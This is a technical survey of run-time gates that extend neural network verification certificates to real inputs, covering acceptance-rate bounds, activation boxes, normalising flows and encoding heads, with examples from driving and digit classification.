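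None of these classifiers controls a vehicle, and some tasks allow much larger margins. On MNIST, one certificate covered 87% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. A controller for a simple scene, trained with verification in mind, might therefore tolerate the runway generator's errors. For braking, the generators would first need to improve greatly, or the developer would need to measure the gap in commands.

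### How many real inputs will the gate accept?

A gate whose proof covers its whole η-neighbourhood gives no false guarantees, but it may reject too much to be useful. Developers can estimate its acceptance rate from held-out inputs. If it accepts a share p̂ of n independent inputs, Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least 1 − δ the true acceptance rate is at least

p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

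Suppose the gate accepts 9,500 of 10,000 inputs. At 95% confidence, the second term is √(2.996/20,000) ≈ 0.0122, so the true rate is at least 93.8%. Ma and colleagues' formula would give 93.6%, because it uses ln(2/δ) to allow for errors in the other direction as well. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so its bound is looser than necessary for a yes-or-no outcome, where an exact binomial calculation gives about 94.6%.

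If the gate is sound, this is also a lower limit on the share of real inputs that the certificate covers. Katz and colleagues' recall is the same quantity for a gate with access to the true state, a perfect search and η = r_max. The inequality holds only if the developer fixes the generator and the threshold before looking at the 10,000 inputs, so recall on training images does not give a valid limit.

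The inputs also have to be independent, which consecutive video frames are not. Akinwande and colleagues' held-out braking data contain 2,487 frames from only 50 drives. If the gate accepted every frame, the exact calculation with 50 independent drives would give a lower limit of 94.2% on the acceptance rate for whole drives. With 2,487 independent frames, the lower limit for frames would have been 99.9%.

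For a controller, coverage should be measured over whole drives, because a single rejected image interrupts the guarantee. If a gate accepts 93.8% of frames and rejections are independent, only 28% of 20-frame drives have no rejections. That share would be higher if rejections clustered in a few drives, but the frame acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they do. The system also needs a safe response to rejection, such as braking, which the developer has to verify separately.

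The limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the held-out inputs. A gate tested on images taken in dry weather may reject nearly all images taken in snow, and an attacker can cause as many rejections as they like by adding noise.

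## Gates that test internal activations or exact latent codes

A pixel-distance gate needs a margin because the certificate covers the generated image G(ẑ), while the classifier's input is x. A gate that checks exactly the condition the proof assumes needs no margin. Suppose a network computes f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input into a list of numbers v and g computes the output from v. A verifier proves that g(v) is acceptable for every v in some set S. At run time, the gate accepts x only if h(x) lies in S. Every accepted input then has an acceptable output, even if the input does not resemble the training images. The list v can be a hidden layer's activations, which are the values its neurons produce for an input, or an exact latent code.

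### Boxes of activations

The simplest choice of S is a box. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, ran a driving network on its training images and recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a layer near the output. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, write the box B as all lists v with

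mᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ Mᵢ for every neuron i,

where mᵢ is the smallest recorded value minus a small buffer δ, and Mᵢ is the largest plus δ. If U is the set of unsafe outputs, the verifier has to prove that g(v) is outside U for every v in B. Then

h(x) ∈ B ⟹ f(x) = g(h(x)) ∉ U.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) gives a small example with two neurons in the monitored layer. The training inputs of one class produce the activations (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). With δ = 0, the box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for v₁ and from 0.45 to 0.51 for v₂. Suppose the rest of the network computes the score 2v₁ − v₂, and a negative score is unsafe. The lowest score in the box is 2 × 0.3 − 0.51 = 0.09, so the whole box is safe, including combinations that no training input produced. An input with activations (0.2, 0.45) scores −0.05, and the gate rejects it because 0.2 is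 below 0.3. The gate also rejects (0.25, 0.45), although its score of 0.05 is safe.

Even an attacker who knows everything about the network can't break this guarantee. The gate checks the same activations that the final layers use, so any change to the pixels that gets the activations into the box also makes the output safe. Attackers could satisfy MagNet's detectors and fool its classifier at the same time because a low reconstruction error didn't constrain the classifier's output. The proof doesn't depend on the early layers, so they can be any size.

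Checking the output f(x) would protect accepted inputs equally well, but the proof shows in advance that no input in the box can fail that check. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) uses such a proof to decide when a robot needs a shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions. A large model turns camera images and instructions into a short context vector. A small network then chooses the action from this vector and safety readings, such as distances to obstacles. A tanh function keeps every number in the context vector between −1 and 1, so the proof's assumption that they lie in this range holds for any image or instruction and needs no monitoring. The robot bypasses the shield whenever the small network's input lies in a certified region.

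This system had no safety violations in simulated tests on three tasks. But its guarantee is weaker than a box proof, because its verifier is probabilistic and shows only that, with high probability, at most a small share of the certified region's volume is unsafe. An attacker who can steer the context vector could aim for the unsafe part.

### A road that bends to the right

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested their method on a network from Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation. They wanted to prove that the network never steers left when the road bends right, but nobody can describe such a road as a formula over pixels. They therefore trained a small extra network to recognise right-hand bends from the activations of the monitored layer. The verifier then searched the recorded set for a point where the extra network detects a right-hand bend and the main network steers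 left.

Cheng and colleagues could prove that the Audi network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, but not that it never suggests steering straight ahead. They suspected the network itself was the main reason. Plain boxes were also often too coarse, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons, which the gate then has to check too. In the two-neuron example, v₂ − v₁ is never more than 0.15 on the recorded inputs. Adding this limit excludes the corner (0.3, 0.51) and raises the lowest possible score from 0.09 to 0.15.

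The guarantee relies on the extra network, whose accuracy is unproved. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend that the extra network misses, the guarantee about such bends holds only with probability 1 − γ. An attacker could deliberately cause such a miss. For some properties, such as whether there was traffic in the next lane, the extra network did hardly better than chance. This may be because layers near the output tend to lose information that the output doesn't need.

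### What a box accepts

A box rejects few ordinary inputs if it is built from enough data. Suppose a developer builds a box for 40 neurons from 10,000 images not used in training. A new image from the same source has at most a 2/10,001 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for a given neuron, so the chance that it falls outside the box is at most 80/10,001, or about 0.8%. A box built from the training images may reject more new images, because the network was fitted to the training images. The test takes only two comparisons per neuron. In Henzinger and colleagues' experiments, monitoring several layers took less than a millisecond per image.

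More detailed sets can reject far more inputs. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) had earlier recorded only which neurons were on or off, and used these patterns to trigger warnings, without a proof. Their monitor for stop signs flagged 32.9% of validation images. Accepting patterns that differed from a recorded one in up to three neurons cut this to 4.6%. If a gate relied on a proof, the developer would have to verify the enlarged set again.

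Activations inside the box prove little about what an image shows. The early layers can map very different images to the same activations, so an image of noise may also land in the box. Henzinger and colleagues note that a point inside a class's box need not come from that class. *Hack The Box* (Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar, 2021) showed that attackers can alter inputs the monitor would normally reject so that it accepts them. Such attacks defeat the box as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but the implication about the output still holds.

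### Exact codes from an invertible generator

A normalising flow is a generator F with as many latent numbers as pixels, built so that it can also run backwards. Every input x has exactly one code, F⁻¹(x), and decoding that code gives back x. Apart from rounding, the reconstruction error is always zero, so the gate has to test the code instead. If the certificate covers every code in Z, then

F⁻¹(x) ∈ Z ⟹ f(x) = f(F(F⁻¹(x))) = y.

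An accepted input is itself one of the certified images, so there is no gap to cover.

Z should contain the codes of most real images and be simple enough for a verifier. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *VeriFlow*, choose the images to which the flow assigns the highest probability density. The density of an image is

p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂F⁻¹/∂x|,

where p_B is the density of the distribution from which the codes come, and the determinant measures how much F⁻¹ stretches or shrinks volume near x. In VeriFlow the determinant is the same everywhere, so the densest region of latent space decodes to the densest region of image space.

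The flow gets this property from additive coupling steps. Each step splits its input into two parts, u and w, and maps them to u and w + m(u), where m is a ReLU network. Subtracting m(u) undoes the step exactly, and shifting w by an amount that depends only on u preserves volume. The other steps are invertible linear maps, which change all volumes by the same factor. The whole flow is piecewise affine (it has the form Wz + b on each of many flat-sided regions), which suits existing verifiers.

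Abu Zaid and colleagues use latent distributions whose density depends only on the ℓ1 norm and falls as the norm grows. The densest region with probability q is then the set ‖z‖₁ ≤ r, where r is the q-quantile of the norm. Linear inequalities describe this set exactly. In two latent dimensions, they are ±z₁ ± z₂ ≤ r for all four choices of sign.

For example, ignoring the usual limits on pixel values, let F(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + |z₁|) and let the codes have density ¼e^(−|z₁|−|z₂|). The norm |z₁| + |z₂| stays below about 3.89 with probability 90%, so the gate uses that value as its threshold. It accepts the input (−2, 3), whose code (−2, 1) has norm 3, and rejects the input (−2, −1), whose code (−2, −3) has norm 5.

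### VeriFlow's experiments

The experiments so far are small. In the 2026 paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow on 28×28 images of handwritten zeros and connected it to a two-layer classifier with 91% accuracy. They proved that, for every code in a set, the classifier gives the decoded image and all images within 0.001 of it the same label. The proof took 3.7 seconds, about as long as checking 160 to 170 images one by one.

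However, the verification tool behaved erratically with several networks at once, so the proof covers only a small box of codes containing less than 1% of the intended set. A gate based on this proof would have to test whether an input's code lies in that box, and might reject almost every real zero. The margin of 0.001 is only a quarter of one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

In the 2024 version of the paper, which used 10×10 digits, Abu Zaid and colleagues proved that classifiers with up to 15 layers give the label 0 throughout part of the set that holds the most likely 1% of zeros. Computing time grew only linearly with depth. The size of the set mattered much more for Marabou, an exact solver, which reached its 200-second limit on a set that ERAN handled in 20 milliseconds using bound propagation.

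### Why high density is not membership

A high density under the flow doesn't prove that an image belongs to the real distribution, because the flow is a trained network and its density can be wrong. In the 2026 paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues checked this by computing the codes of real digits. The norms of the codes matched the model's predictions almost perfectly, but their directions did not. For images of the digit 0, only about half of the latent coordinates passed a test for being positive and negative equally often. The set ‖z‖₁ ≤ r includes all directions, so it probably contains many codes that no real digit has. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that their sets cover the real data well but are likely to contain images outside it.

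In many dimensions, the set can contain codes very unlike those seen in training. Suppose 784 latent numbers each have the density ½e^(−|z|), so that their absolute values average 1. A typical code has a norm of about 784, and its largest number is about 7. The densest region holding 1% of the probability contains the codes with norms below about 720. One of these is (719, 0, …, 0), which has a higher density than a typical code even though no code in training would have contained a number that large. The 2024 paper reports that solvers tend to return such extreme points, which often decode to images unlike the training data. Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced the problem by using a distribution whose norm doesn't grow with the dimension.

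A developer can also adjust r until the set contains a chosen share of held-out images. This controls how many ordinary images the gate accepts, but not which other images it accepts. A single set that covers several classes also contains images between them, as the two-moons generator's range did. Training a separate flow for each digit, as Abu Zaid and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### A latent set inside the classifier

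Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, also use exact codes, but compute them from a hidden layer. They split a trained classifier into early layers h and final layers g, and attach an invertible encoding head e, which turns the activations h(x) into a latent code of the same length. Together with a decoder, h and e form a variational autoencoder. The decoder is used for training and for displaying counterexamples, but the proof does without it. The verifier checks that

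for all z in Z, g(e⁻¹(z)) = y.

If the code e(h(x)) of a photograph x lies in Z, then e⁻¹ turns it back into h(x), so f(x) = g(h(x)) = y. The path here begins at the portrait's activations, not at its reconstruction, where the turning-head certificate began, so the certificate covers the original photograph.

The method is closely related to the activation box. Hanspal and Lomuscio found that a single-layer encoding head was usually enough. If that layer is linear, a box of latent codes corresponds to a slanted box of activations, with directions learned from data.

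The main experiment used segments between the codes of two images, such as a portrait and its mirror image. The first two rows of the table are for classifiers that predict gender from portraits. The times are averages for successful proofs.

| Classifier | Segments proved out of 100, using decoders | Segments proved out of 100, using encoding heads |
|---|---|---|
| 64×64 portraits, 6,000 ReLU neurons | 0 to 64 (7 to 22 seconds) | 88 to 99 (0.4 to 2.7 seconds) |
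| 128×128 portraits, 72,000 ReLU neurons | 0 to 66 (33 to 35 seconds) | 95 to 96 (0.4 to 1.9 seconds) |
| ResNet18, a standard deep network, on 64×64 traffic signs | not reported | 94 to 96 (2.1 to 3.8 seconds) |

The encoding-head proofs are fast because they cover only the final layers, which have at most about 1,500 neurons. The zeros in the decoder column come from the largest decoder. The two methods certify different sets, so the higher success rates don't show that the classifiers are more robust than the decoder-based tests suggested. Some of the failures also weren't genuine, since only 34% of the counterexamples for portraits decoded to an image that the whole classifier got wrong. A short search starting from each of the others always found a counterexample that did.

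Hanspal and Lomuscio did not propose a run-time gate, and a useful gate would need a latent set with volume rather than a line segment. When they tried boxes around the code of an image, the largest half-width they could certify with 32 latent dimensions was 0.01, and certification succeeded for fewer than 10% of the boxes they tested. They also did not establish whether Z contains the codes of the images it is meant to represent. For example, a photograph of a half-turned head may have a code far from the segment between the codes of the two profiles.

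### Compared with a pixel-distance gate

| Gate | Test at run time | What the proof covers | Reported scale | Main unproved premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Some certified image is within η of x | All images within η of a certified image | 8×16 camera images, margin not reported | Images that close share the certified label |
| Activation box | Each monitored activation is within its range | The final layers, for every activation in the box | Final layers of Audi's driving network | The image shows what its activations suggest |
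| Flow | F⁻¹(x) lies in Z | The classifier, for every image decoded from Z | 28×28 digits, under 1% of the intended set | Images decoded from Z belong to the class |
| Encoding head | e(h(x)) lies in Z | The final layers, for every code in Z | Photographs up to 128×128, mostly line segments | Photographs with codes in Z belong to the class |

Without the pixel margin, it is harder to defend the premise that an accepted image has the certified label. If η is small enough, it is reasonable to assume that an image within η of a certified 7 is also a 7. Similar activations do not justify the same assumption, because they come from the network whose mistakes the gate is meant to catch. If an attacker alters a stop sign so that its activations look like those of a speed-limit sign, the box for speed-limit signs accepts it. A box proof is therefore most useful for ruling out outputs that are unacceptable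 whatever the image shows, such as a steering angle beyond the car's limits. A flow is independent of the classifier, but when an attacker chooses the image, the flow's density is no more reliable than activations as evidence of the label.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) favours monitoring states with a clear meaning over monitoring "opaque neural activations". The obstacle distances in Corsi and colleagues' robots are such states, although the proof then depends on the sensors being accurate. The paper also warns that not every verified property can be monitored directly. For example, Audi's car would need another network or a reliable map to recognise a right-hand bend.

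Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods can't deliver provable guarantees for such systems, partly because verifiers can't handle large networks. They propose statistical guarantees based on a failure rate that weights each input by how often it occurs in use. Like other estimates from ordinary data, this rate doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker chooses.
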